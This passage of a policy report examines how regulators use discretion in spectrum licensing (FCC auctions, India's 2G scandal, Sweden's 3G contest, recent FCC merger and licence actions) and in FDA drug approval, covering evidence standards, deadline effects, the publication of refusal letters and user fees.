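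The record on small firms is mixed. The FCC told Congress that 484 of 608 early winners were "designated entities", mainly small businesses that could qualify for discounts or easier terms, but GAO considered the evidence on small businesses unclear. Some of the help backfired. NextWave, a start-up, bid $4.7 billion in 1996 on an instalment plan, went bankrupt, and fought the FCC over the licences until it won in the Supreme Court in 2003. Much of the spectrum sat unused during the dispute.

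For a while the commission also kept a small merit contest, the "pioneer preference", which let it reserve a licence for a company that had developed important new technology. A congressional hearing, *FCC Implementation of Spectrum Auctions* (1994), dealt with the problem that some firms would get licences free while their competitors had to pay for them. The FCC decided to charge the pioneers 90% of the market value. Auctions reached commercial radio and television last, when a 1998 rule extended them to new broadcast stations. GAO noted that the FCC had no authority to auction licences in the contested renewal cases still pending.

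### Why auctions suit spectrum

Two firms usually cannot use the same frequency in the same place, so the government has to turn someone away whatever method it uses. Bids provide useful information about who should get the licence. If one company expects to earn $80 million from a licence and another expects $50 million, the first can outbid the second, and often it expects to earn more because it will serve more people. In a hearing, officials would have to guess at this from the companies' promises.

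The FCC can also easily divide spectrum by frequency, area and length of licence, so a single auction can have dozens of winners. A winner that overestimated its prospects can sell its licence to another company. The main harm one user does to others is interference. The FCC doesn't need to know much about each winner because it can limit interference with the same technical rules for every licence holder.

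The highest bid is a poor guide to who should get a licence when firms are bidding to avoid competition. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million, but it and a newcomer would earn $40 million each if the newcomer got a licence. The newcomer will bid up to $40 million, but the monopolist will bid up to the $60 million it would lose if the newcomer won. Customers would be better off with two companies. Regulators therefore often limit how much spectrum one firm can hold, which brings back some judgement.

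A government cannot use an auction to find out whether an activity is safe enough to allow. The amount a drug company would pay for approval would reflect how much it expected to sell, and the same problem would arise if developers bid for permission to release AI models.

### India's 2G licences

India shows how much discretion officials can have even under a simple rule. In January 2008 its telecoms ministry, under A. Raja, issued 122 licences for second-generation mobile services. The ministry was supposed to serve applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, so it had no merit criteria to manipulate. It charged a price set in 2001, when India had only a few million mobile users.

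Officials controlled the queue. The ministry retroactively moved the application deadline to an earlier date, which excluded many firms. It also ranked applicants by when they met the conditions of the offer, then gave them a few hours' notice one afternoon to collect their letters and pay. Some firms arrived with bank drafts already prepared. Two of the winners soon sold large stakes to foreign companies at prices that valued the licences at several times what the winners had paid.

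India's national auditor estimated in 2010 that the state might have lost as much as 1.76 trillion rupees, about $39 billion at the time. In 2012 the Supreme Court cancelled all 122 licences, finding that the process had been arbitrary and unconstitutional. The government auctioned some of the spectrum that November and raised about a third of what it had hoped for. High reserve prices were partly to blame, but the result made the auditor's largest estimate look doubtful.

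In December 2017 a special court acquitted Raja and everyone tried with him, because the prosecution had failed to prove its charges. The Delhi High Court agreed in 2024 to hear an appeal. The acquittals are consistent with the cancellation of the licences, because a court can see from the record that a process treated applicants unfairly, but convicting someone of corruption requires proof of what they intended or received, which is much harder to get. Companies that had invested in the cancelled licences lost them whether or not they had done anything wrong.

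### A merit contest with defenders

Sweden awarded four licences for third-generation mobile networks in December 2000 through a merit contest, usually called a beauty contest in Europe. Ten companies applied. The regulator checked whether each could carry out its plan, then favoured those that promised to cover the most people and territory soonest. It charged almost nothing for the licences, so that companies could spend their money on masts in a large, thinly populated country.

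Telia's loss is the clearest evidence in the contest's favour. Telia was the former monopoly and the state still owned most of it, so a captured regulator would surely have given it a licence. It appealed and lost again. The process took months, and anyone could check the result against a few published criteria.

The Swedish regulator seems to have chosen honestly but, as with the American hearings, it could not make companies keep promises they had exaggerated to win. The winners had promised to cover nearly the whole population by the end of 2003, and they missed the deadline. One of them, Orange, left the country without building a network. Telia, which had lost the contest, entered the market anyway by sharing a network with one of the winners. Swedish coverage eventually became very wide, and companies that had paid enormous sums at auction in Britain and Germany were late too.

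### Discretion after the auction

Many licences require the holder to build a network by a deadline, and the FCC can grant extensions or threaten to take the licence back. EchoStar, the owner of Dish, held a large amount of spectrum, some of it bought at auction. In 2024 FCC staff gave it more time to build its 5G network. In May 2025 Brendan Carr, whom Donald Trump had made chairman, opened an inquiry into whether the company had met its obligations. SpaceX, which wanted some of the frequencies for its satellites, had complained that EchoStar was barely using them.

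EchoStar replied that it had met every deadline. It said the uncertainty had frozen its plans, and it withheld interest payments to its lenders. Trump met its chairman in June and urged a deal. By September EchoStar had agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to SpaceX for about $17 billion, and Carr ended the inquiry on the basis that the company had met its obligations.

The FCC never established that EchoStar had broken a rule. The company's record of building was much the same in September as in May, but the spectrum would now have different owners. The government got a result that no auction rule required, and the buyers included a company that had lobbied for the inquiry. Carr's defenders can argue that this was still good regulation, because build-out deadlines exist to stop companies hoarding spectrum and the buyers were likely to use it sooner.

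Mergers give the commission more leverage, since it must approve the transfer of any broadcast licence. Officials have long used this power to obtain concessions they could not easily require by rule. When Comcast bought NBCUniversal in 2011, under a Democratic chairman, it had to offer cheap internet access to poor families. A company that disputes a condition risks losing the whole deal while it waits for a court, so it normally agrees.

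In July 2025 the FCC voted two to one to approve the $8.4 billion merger of Skydance and Paramount, which owns CBS. Skydance had promised to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, to feature a range of political viewpoints, and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. Three weeks earlier, Paramount had paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Donald Trump over the editing of a CBS interview. Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the merger. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed Skydance's promises as a way to restore trust in the news. The Democratic commissioner, Anna Gomez, dissented and called the promises government control over newsrooms.

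Records released since then raise questions about how voluntary the promises were. Luján (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Carr about emails in which an FCC lawyer, nine days before the approval, returned an edited file named "Draft DEI letter Paramount". FCC staff had also held a meeting in March 2025 that covered their "approach to conditions". *FOIA documents show FCC Nominee Danielle Thumann Severs' involvement* (Allen, 2026) recounts that the group Protect Democracy had requested records of the lawyer's work under the Freedom of Information Act. The file name suggests that officials helped write a commitment that the company then presented as its own, but this is not established, since Luján was still asking who had drafted the letter. Carr defended both the lawyer and the review, according to *Carr Defends GOP FCC Nominee, Paramount-Skydance Review* (Neenan, 2026).

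ProPublica's *FCC officials took pricey gifts from Paramount* (2026) reported that commissioners accepted tickets to the Kennedy Center Honors gala from Paramount while the company needed approval for billion-dollar deals. Ethics experts told ProPublica that the gifts compromised the commissioners' impartiality, and Johnson's *FCC commissioners face ethics complaints for taking luxury gifts from Paramount* (2026) reported that ethics complaints followed. The tickets were worth little compared with an $8.4 billion merger, and they are poor evidence of why any commissioner voted as they did. They look more like the social influence Kwak describes than a bribe.

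### The ABC licences

Renewals are nearly automatic under the 1996 law, but the FCC can choose when stations must apply. In April 2026 it ordered eight ABC-owned stations to apply two to five years early, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals*. The order came shortly after ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made a joke that infuriated Trump, who called for him to be fired.

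The government said that the order had nothing to do with the joke. *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that its lawyers argued the FCC needed more information for an investigation into discrimination. *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’* (Hearn, 2026) reports that Carr also insisted the commission had made no decision on the licences. But a review can put pressure on a broadcaster without ending in a refusal, because the broadcaster faces the threat of refusal until the review is over.

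ABC and its parent, Disney, sued in August, and on 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the early review. She found that ABC was likely to show that the FCC had retaliated against it for protected speech, and wrote that "this is not a close case". The ruling is preliminary, and an FCC spokesperson called the decision to grant ABC's request "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". AliKhan refused to forbid informal threats in general because ABC had not specified what they might be (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*).

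Gomez said the ruling exposed the FCC as a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when companies resist (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). This view is probably too optimistic. Disney could afford to sue, and it still spent seven months under review. Paramount needed its merger approved, so it had much more to lose from a long fight.

### From a fixed cap to case-by-case review

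The FCC gave itself more discretion in August 2026, when it voted to repeal the national cap on television ownership. Under the cap, one company's stations could reach no more than 39% of American households with a television. From January 2027 the commission will judge each deal above that level separately.

The FCC (2026) made a reasonable case for reviewing mergers case by case. A blanket ban stops officials from considering the facts, so it blocks good mergers along with bad ones, and the commission wants the "flexibility to approve deals that are in the public interest". It said that this kind of review had worked well for radio mergers since Congress abolished the national limit on radio stations in 1996. Broadcasters also compete with streaming services that have no such limit.

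However, a company could check for itself whether it was under the 39% cap, whereas nobody can check in advance whether a merger serves the public interest. Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*, quotes an expert's warning that the change would let Carr "shake down" broadcasters. Other critics complain that the commission is too lenient. Techdirt's *Brendan Carr Ignores The Law, Rubber Stamps More Right Wing Media Consolidation* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, accuses it of approving mergers between conservative companies with little scrutiny. Both complaints could be right if the FCC is lenient with its allies and harsh with its opponents, which is what political capture would look like. But the evidence for leniency is mixed. Nexstar, one of the companies Techdirt was referring to, agreed to pay $80,500 to end an investigation connected with its licence renewals,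 according to Law360's *FCC Inks $80K Consent Decree With Nexstar*.

Carr's handling of four complaints about television stations is a better test of consistency. The previous chairwoman dismissed all four in January 2025. Within days of taking over, Carr revived the ones against ABC, CBS and NBC stations, but not the one against Fox's station in Philadelphia. The Fox challenge was about the company's fitness to hold a licence after it broadcast false claims about the 2020 election, while the others concerned particular programmes. Even so, the three he revived involved networks Trump had attacked.

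The group behind the Fox challenge has struggled to get a court to hear it. Anyone who objects to a decision by FCC staff must normally ask the commissioners to review it before suing, and the commissioners have no deadline to answer. The group told an appeals court that the FCC was using this process to avoid judicial review of major decisions, according to Law360's *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told*. The commission denies delaying its review and has asked the court to reject the group's request, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*. The dispute matters more now that staff are deciding larger questions, such as the 2026 waiver of one of the main media ownership rules, which they granted without a vote of the full commission. Earlier chairs had also left major decisions to staff, as Law360's *FCC Staff Are Making Big Decisions,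 But The Tactic Isn't New* points out.

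## How often are new drugs approved, and how consistently?

About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Most of the others fail in trials and their makers never apply for approval, so the FDA refuses few of them. It approves roughly 70% of applications at the first review, and some of the rest after the company supplies more evidence. Drug reviewers apply a narrower legal standard than export or broadcasting officials and have much better data. Even so, the amount of evidence they accept varies with the disease and has fallen over time.

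### From the first trial to a decision

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days. The FDA can also order a clinical hold, which stops a trial until the company deals with a danger to patients. In fiscal 2025 companies sent 239 responses to these holds, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

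Researchers first look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. Later trials test for signs of benefit, and the last and largest usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. A company can ask the FDA to agree to the design of an important trial before it starts, including what the trial will measure and how the company will analyse the results. The FDA received 133 of these requests in fiscal 2025 and aims to answer within 45 days. An agreement makes it harder for either side to change the test after seeing the results.

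The company then submits an application, which can exceed 100,000 pages. The FDA first checks whether it is complete enough to review. Refusals at this point are rare, and some are avoidable. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that in 26.2% of the refusal letters it studied, the FDA had already given advice that the applicant ignored. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists then examine the data, often repeating the company's analyses, and inspectors may visit the factory.

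For difficult cases, the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the drug in public and take a non-binding vote. In *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies and found that committees and the FDA usually agreed. This may only mean that both read the same data the same way. The share of newly approved drugs that the FDA had sent to committees fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

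If the FDA refuses an application, it sends a complete response letter that lists the problems and often explains how to fix them. The company can run another trial, appeal to a more senior official or give up. A resubmission starts a new review, so a drug that is refused at first is often approved later.

### What counts as substantial evidence

The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which it defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA traditionally took this to mean two convincing trials. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial could be enough if other evidence supported it. Reviewers must also decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

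This is a much narrower question than whether a licence would serve the public interest. The FDA does not have to rank rival applicants, and approving one drug does not prevent it from approving another. It has no authority to refuse a drug because of its price or because the maker has behaved badly in an unrelated business.

A drug company and its reviewer also work from the same trial evidence, and they have usually discussed the trial's design beforehand. An export official, by contrast, has to predict what a foreign buyer will do, partly from intelligence that the exporter cannot see. The company and the reviewer can still disagree about whether a drug that shrinks tumours will help patients live longer, or how many extra strokes are acceptable in return for less pain, but another expert with the data can check the reasoning.

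Forrest and colleagues point out that the FDA has no explicit criteria for weighing these factors, which makes it hard to tell undue influence from legitimate judgement. Reviewers have less discretion than the older broadcast hearings allowed, but they still have plenty when they must decide whether one trial is convincing.

### Approval rates

The approval rate depends on where one starts counting.

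| Starting point | Period | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering human trials | older studies | about 10% |
| Applications for novel drugs, first review | submitted 2000–2012 | 50% |
| Applications for novel drugs, eventually | submitted 2000–2012 | 73.5% |
| Standard applications, first review | filed fiscal 2024 | 68% |
| Priority applications, first review | filed fiscal 2024 | 76% |

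*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites the research behind the 10% figure. If about three-quarters of applications eventually succeed, companies seek approval for only 13 or 14 of every 100 drugs they begin testing in people. They abandon the rest without a refusal, often because a trial has shown that the drug doesn't work. The same selection problem affects export statistics, but drug companies that decide not to apply usually have good evidence for that decision.

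Of the 302 applications in the figures for 2000 to 2012, the FDA approved 151 the first time and another 71 after at least one resubmission, with a median delay of 435 days for those 71. Nearly half of the drugs that failed at first were thus approved later. Of the 151 initial failures, 24 involved uncertainty about the right dose, a problem that more work before the final trials might have prevented. Researchers could follow each application to its end and so separate delays from lasting refusals, which outsiders cannot do for export licences.

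The share of applications approved at the first review has varied a lot. For standard applications, it fell to 50% among those filed in fiscal 2020 and rose to 68% for fiscal 2024, although the latest figure is preliminary. The share for priority applications, which are for drugs that might substantially improve the treatment of a serious condition, ranged from 69% to 89% over the decade. These swings do not prove that the FDA changed its standards, because it receives only about 130 to 175 applications a year and their quality varies.

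The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that 39 (85%) of the 46 novel drugs that the agency's main drug centre approved in 2025 succeeded on the first review. This figure is flattering because it leaves out every drug that the FDA refused. The centre also sent 19 refusal letters for novel drugs that year, so approvals made up about 71% of its decisions.

Other countries' rates are hard to compare. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, Health Canada approved 257 of the 272 new drugs (94%) it considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. The agency formally refused only two submissions, but a count of refusals would miss 11 others that companies withdrew after officials found problems serious enough to prevent approval.

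### Do similar drugs need similar evidence?

Each FDA review division covers a group of diseases, and some have been much faster than others. DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok (2014), in *An FDA Report Card*, found that the cancer and antiviral divisions approved drugs about three times as fast as the slowest divisions, which included neurology. They argued that neither staffing nor the difficulty of the work explained the gap. Research summarised by Forrest and colleagues also found that neurological and heart drugs had a history of delay, and review times for these drugs fell the most after the FDA began charging companies fees in return for faster decisions. A slow division may still apply the same standard as a fast one. People with advanced cancer may also reasonably want the FDA to accept more uncertainty than people with high blood pressure do.

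The trials behind approvals vary in number and in what they measure. Downing and colleagues (2014) examined the main trials for 188 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2012, some of them for more than one use. For 37% of the approved uses, the evidence of benefit came from a single main trial. For 45%, it came only from trials that measured a surrogate, such as a laboratory result or tumour size, rather than whether patients lived longer or felt better.

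*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* found that the average number of trials supporting an approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69.4% of approved drugs had only one. Fewer trials need not mean a lower standard, because one large trial can be more informative than three small ones, and it is hard to recruit patients for trials of rare-disease drugs. But under the same statute, a company that applied in 2016 would probably have expected to need more trials than one that applied in 2024.

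Comparing the FDA with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is a useful check on consistency because the two often judge the same drug from similar data. From 2013 to 2023 the FDA approved 583 novel drugs and the EMA approved 424, according to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*. The FDA alone approved 185, and the EMA alone approved 42. These last two figures overstate how often the agencies disagree, since a company may not have applied in Europe or may still have been awaiting a decision there.

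Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on 107 drugs that companies had submitted to both. The final decisions matched in 98% of cases. When the agencies disagreed, they had often drawn different conclusions about how well the drug worked. Such close agreement suggests that shared data make decisions much more consistent. However, staff at the two agencies talk to each other and could share the same mistakes. There is no similar test for export licences or broadcast hearings.

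The FDA and the European agency still differ in attitude. Forrest and colleagues describe interviews with 13 senior regulators about cancer drugs, in which the FDA came across as more willing than the European agency to take risks for early access and more open to patients' views.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Under fee agreements that began in 1992, the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications by a deadline, which by the 2000s was ten months for standard applications and six for priority ones. For novel drugs, the review period now starts after a 60-day check, so the deadlines fall 12 and 8 months after submission. The median approval times in fiscal 2025 were exactly 12 and 8 months.

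Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, asked whether the deadlines led reviewers to hurry. They found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before the deadline, which had not happened before 1992. They then compared how often these drugs and drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn from the market or given new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label. About 14% of the deadline drugs ran into severe trouble, compared with 3% of the others.

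The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. One of its officials also argued that most new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many itself. His corrected figures, given in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, still showed a large gap. The FDA published its own count, which covered the same number of drugs.

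| Later problem | 88 drugs approved near the deadline | 226 other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal or boxed warning (Carpenter's revised count) | 15% | 5% |
| Safety withdrawal (FDA's count) | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| New boxed warning (FDA's count) | 11.4% | 8.4% |

Most of the disagreement is about the other drugs. Carpenter's 5% amounts to about 11 drugs with any severe problem, whereas the FDA counted 19 with new boxed warnings alone. Neither difference in the FDA's data was statistically significant. Even if deadlines had no effect, gaps this large would arise by chance about 19% of the time for withdrawals and 40% for warnings. But the FDA counted only 11 withdrawals in total, too few to reliably detect a doubling of the risk, so its data neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

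Carpenter and others repeated the finding in 2012 with more years of data. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the new study contained errors and ignored other likely causes, and that the link disappeared once they corrected for both. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also worked on the FDA's earlier reply, so both sides had a stake in the argument.

Cohen and colleagues instead looked for rushes of approvals that no official deadline could explain. In the United States, 15% of approvals came in December, nearly twice an even monthly share. In a group of other countries, 21% did. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious side effects, even when the researchers compared drugs for the same disease. They found no sign that the drugs approved in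 December were harder to review or that companies had timed their applications.

This is probably better evidence that haste matters, because a holiday has nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is. The measure of harm is weak, though, because drugs that more people take also attract more reports. Cohen and colleagues estimated that hurried reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not count the lives saved by getting good drugs to patients sooner, so they could not say whether patients were worse off overall.

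### Too strict or too lax?

Peltzman (1973) made the classic case that the FDA is too strict. A 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug works. Peltzman used data from earlier years to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction, and he found little evidence that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market. He estimated that consumers lost as much overall as they would have from a 5–10% tax on medicines.

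Critics answered that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that it fell in countries without the new law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore probably caused some, but not all, of the American decline. Peltzman also judged drugs largely by how well they sold, which works only if doctors quickly discover which ones are useless. When the FDA had experts review older medicines, it eventually classed 1,051 of 3,443 products as ineffective, and many doctors had evidently not discovered this.

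Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argued that the FDA is too strict about some diseases and too lax about others. A standard trial counts as a success only if a useless drug would have less than a 2.5% chance of doing as well. With a looser threshold, more useless drugs pass but fewer effective ones fail.

Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which 50 work, in trials that detect a working drug 80% of the time at the 2.5% threshold. The FDA would then approve about one useless drug and miss ten good ones. At a 25% threshold, with the same trials, it would approve 12 or 13 useless drugs but miss only one good drug. Loosening the threshold is worthwhile if missing a good drug does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as approving a useless one.

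Isakov and his co-authors estimated these harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, cites the pancreatic result as proof that caution kills. The prostate result, from the same model, supports the opposite complaint, that the usual standard is too lenient.

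The calculation probably exaggerates how strict the FDA is about deadly diseases, because the agency does not apply the 2.5% threshold mechanically. Under accelerated approval, it can license a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint and require the company to confirm the benefit later. According to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, by the end of 2021 the FDA had converted 50% of these approvals to ordinary ones, 38% were still unconfirmed, and companies or the agency had withdrawn 12%. The median time to withdrawal was about ten years, during which patients kept taking the drugs.

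*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports that fewer than 2% of all new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 later left the market. This suggests that the agency rarely approves a disastrous drug. The withdrawal rate is a poor measure of smaller mistakes, because a drug that is ineffective but not dangerous can stay on sale for decades.

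### Reversals and disputed refusals

Some recent decisions are hard to reconcile. Mesoblast applied to sell Ryoncil, a cell therapy for children with a dangerous complication of bone marrow transplants, based on a study of 55 patients with no comparison group. FDA staff repeatedly said it needed a randomised trial. After a second refusal, the agency changed its mind "based on additional consideration", according to Citeline's *A Decade Of Novel CDER Approvals, By The Numbers*, and approved the therapy in December 2024. Seven months later it refused Replimune's skin cancer treatment RP1, partly because that study also had no comparison group, *PharmaCircle FDA Approvals* reports. The FDA could defend both decisions, since the children had no approved alternative and melanoma patients had several. But neither company could easily have predicted its outcome from the FDA's requirement that studies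 be "adequate and well-controlled".

Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?* raised a similar question in early 2026. The FDA had accepted the size of leucovorin's effect as a reason to approve it for a rare brain disorder, but wanted a new trial of another drug, idebenone. Around the same time, it refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then agreed about a week later.

Other refusals were more predictable. On 13 November 2026 the FDA turned down Summit's lung cancer drug ivonescimab, and a week later it refused a therapy from Capricor. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, argues that the FDA's warnings were already public. Summit itself had disclosed in 2025 that the agency wanted a statistically significant improvement in survival. Disappointed companies often call a refusal inconsistent, so the agency's earlier advice is a better guide to its consistency than their complaints.

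In 2025 the FDA's then commissioner, Marty Makary, introduced vouchers meant to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities. The first novel drug to complete a review with one was Disc Medicine's bitopertin. The FDA refused it because the company had not shown that improving the surrogate endpoint would help patients, so the voucher evidently did not lower the standard in that case. By November 2026 the agency appeared to have quietly paused the programme, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

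These cases come from an unsettled period for the FDA, which lost many staff in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). The agency met all ten of its review-time goals for applications received in fiscal 2024 and was on course to meet eight of ten for 2025, so the losses had not yet caused widespread delays. But those goals measure only whether decisions arrive on time. An agency with fewer experienced reviewers could keep meeting them while its decisions became less consistent, and detecting the change would take years of safety records and resubmissions.

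## Can the public see how drugs are approved, and do industry or politics bend the result?

The FDA publishes its reasons for approving a new drug, including disagreements among its staff. It kept most of its reasons for refusing drugs secret until 2025, and has published them only intermittently since. Drug companies could influence the agency in several ways, such as through fees, future jobs for its staff and payments to its outside advisers. Most studies of these show that companies had an opportunity to influence decisions, but few show that a decision changed as a result.

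### What the FDA publishes after an approval

A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its review file within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The file contains reports by the doctors, statisticians and chemists who examined the application, and a summary that must note important disagreements. The FDA also publishes the briefing papers and transcripts of its advisory committee meetings, so anyone can read what the outside experts saw and how each voted.

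The same law requires companies to register most trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and usually to post the results within a year of finishing. Many miss the deadline. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that results had been posted on time for 41% of them, and either on time or late for 64%.

Researchers can use the FDA's review files to check what doctors hear from companies and read in journals. Turner and colleagues (2008) used them to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36, and 11 more appeared in a form that made them look successful. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. Nobody could do a similar study of export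 licences, because the files are confidential.

### What companies left out about refusals

For decades, the FDA's regulations kept even the existence of an unapproved application confidential unless the company had disclosed it. When the FDA refused to approve a drug, the public had to rely on the company's account. Publicly traded companies usually told investors about a refusal, but they could choose which of the FDA's reasons to mention.

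In a 2015 study in the medical journal the BMJ, Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues measured how much companies left out of their press releases. They took 61 complete response letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013, divided them into 687 statements of what was wrong, and looked for each one in the company's release. The table gives the results reported in Gaffney (2015), *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*.

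| Content of the FDA's letters | Number | Also in the company's press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or benefit | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 18% of the complete response letters in an FDA study, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015).

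The 14% figure exaggerates the problem a little, because it gives a minor complaint about a factory the same weight as a safety problem. Companies were much more likely to mention a demand for a new trial, which investors would most want to know about, but they still left out 13 of the 32 demands. They also left out higher death rates in six cases out of seven, and it is hard to see an innocent reason for that. Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to begin a review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that they announced only 16 of 103 such refusals and 5% of the FDA's reasons.

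### Publishing the refusal letters

An FDA task force proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but companies objected that they contained confidential business information. According to BioPharma Dive, two later commissioners, Scott Gottlieb and Robert Califf, considered the idea but dropped it for administrative and legal reasons.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 letters and called the release "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that these letters concerned drugs the FDA had later approved, and that the vast majority were already in its published review files. The larger change came in September, when the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. The FDA said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information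 and personal details, but keep company names.

The letters exposed some differences between what companies and officials had said. According to PharmaVoice, Corcept's explanation to investors of why the FDA had refused its Cushing's syndrome drug did not match the agency's letter. Another letter showed that the FDA had insisted on a placebo group in a trial of Regenxbio's Hunter syndrome gene therapy. Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* thought companies had become more forthcoming. This is plausible, since a company that misdescribes a letter now risks exposure, but nobody seems to have repeated Lurie's count to check.

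In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing letters about unapproved applications. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), the firm found that at least 36 of 127 such letters had revealed an application that was not previously public. It also argued that rivals could learn from a company's expensive mistakes for free, and that an unfavorable letter might deter the investors needed to finish developing a drug. It asked that companies at least get a chance to object before publication.

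Companies are right that publishing would help their rivals, but that is also the main argument for it. If one company discovers that a trial design cannot satisfy the FDA and this stays secret, others may repeat the mistake and enroll patients in trials that cannot answer the question. Europe has published more for years without destroying its drug industry. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) explains that the European Medicines Agency usually issues an assessment or a plain-language summary after it refuses a drug or a company withdraws an application. The agency lets companies propose and justify deletions, but it makes the final decision.

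The FDA stopped publishing refusal letters in April, after the petition arrived, and released another 14 on 10 July. Fierce Biotech reports that the agency has proposed a rule to confirm the commissioner's power to release the letters and asked Congress for explicit authority. In November, Liu reported that publication appeared to have paused again. Public access to refusals therefore still depends on what the agency's leaders choose to release, whereas the law guarantees access to files on new drugs the agency approves.

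### User fees

In 1992, Congress first allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs, to pay for more reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Fees have recently paid for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, and taxpayers for the rest.

The fee law lasts five years at a time, and the current one expires in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA and industry negotiate a written agreement on performance goals, such as how quickly the agency will decide on applications and hold meetings. Patients and other groups can comment. The health secretary must send the next set of agreements to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs*.

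BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association, argues that the fees do not change safety standards or force the FDA to take shortcuts. The goals do concern speed, and a company pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves or refuses its drug, so no company can buy an approval this way. The industry as a whole has more leverage, because the FDA must agree the terms of renewal with the companies it regulates and would have to lay off many reviewers if Congress let the law expire.

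The fees made decisions faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs in the programme's early years saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. Their estimate of harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale. The disputed research on approvals near the deadline comes closest to showing that the negotiated goals made decisions worse. Even if that research is right, it is evidence of haste, not favouritism. The effect of industry money is also hard to isolate, because the FDA might have made the same decisions if taxpayers had paid for the extra reviewers and Congress had set the same deadlines.

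### Jobs in industry

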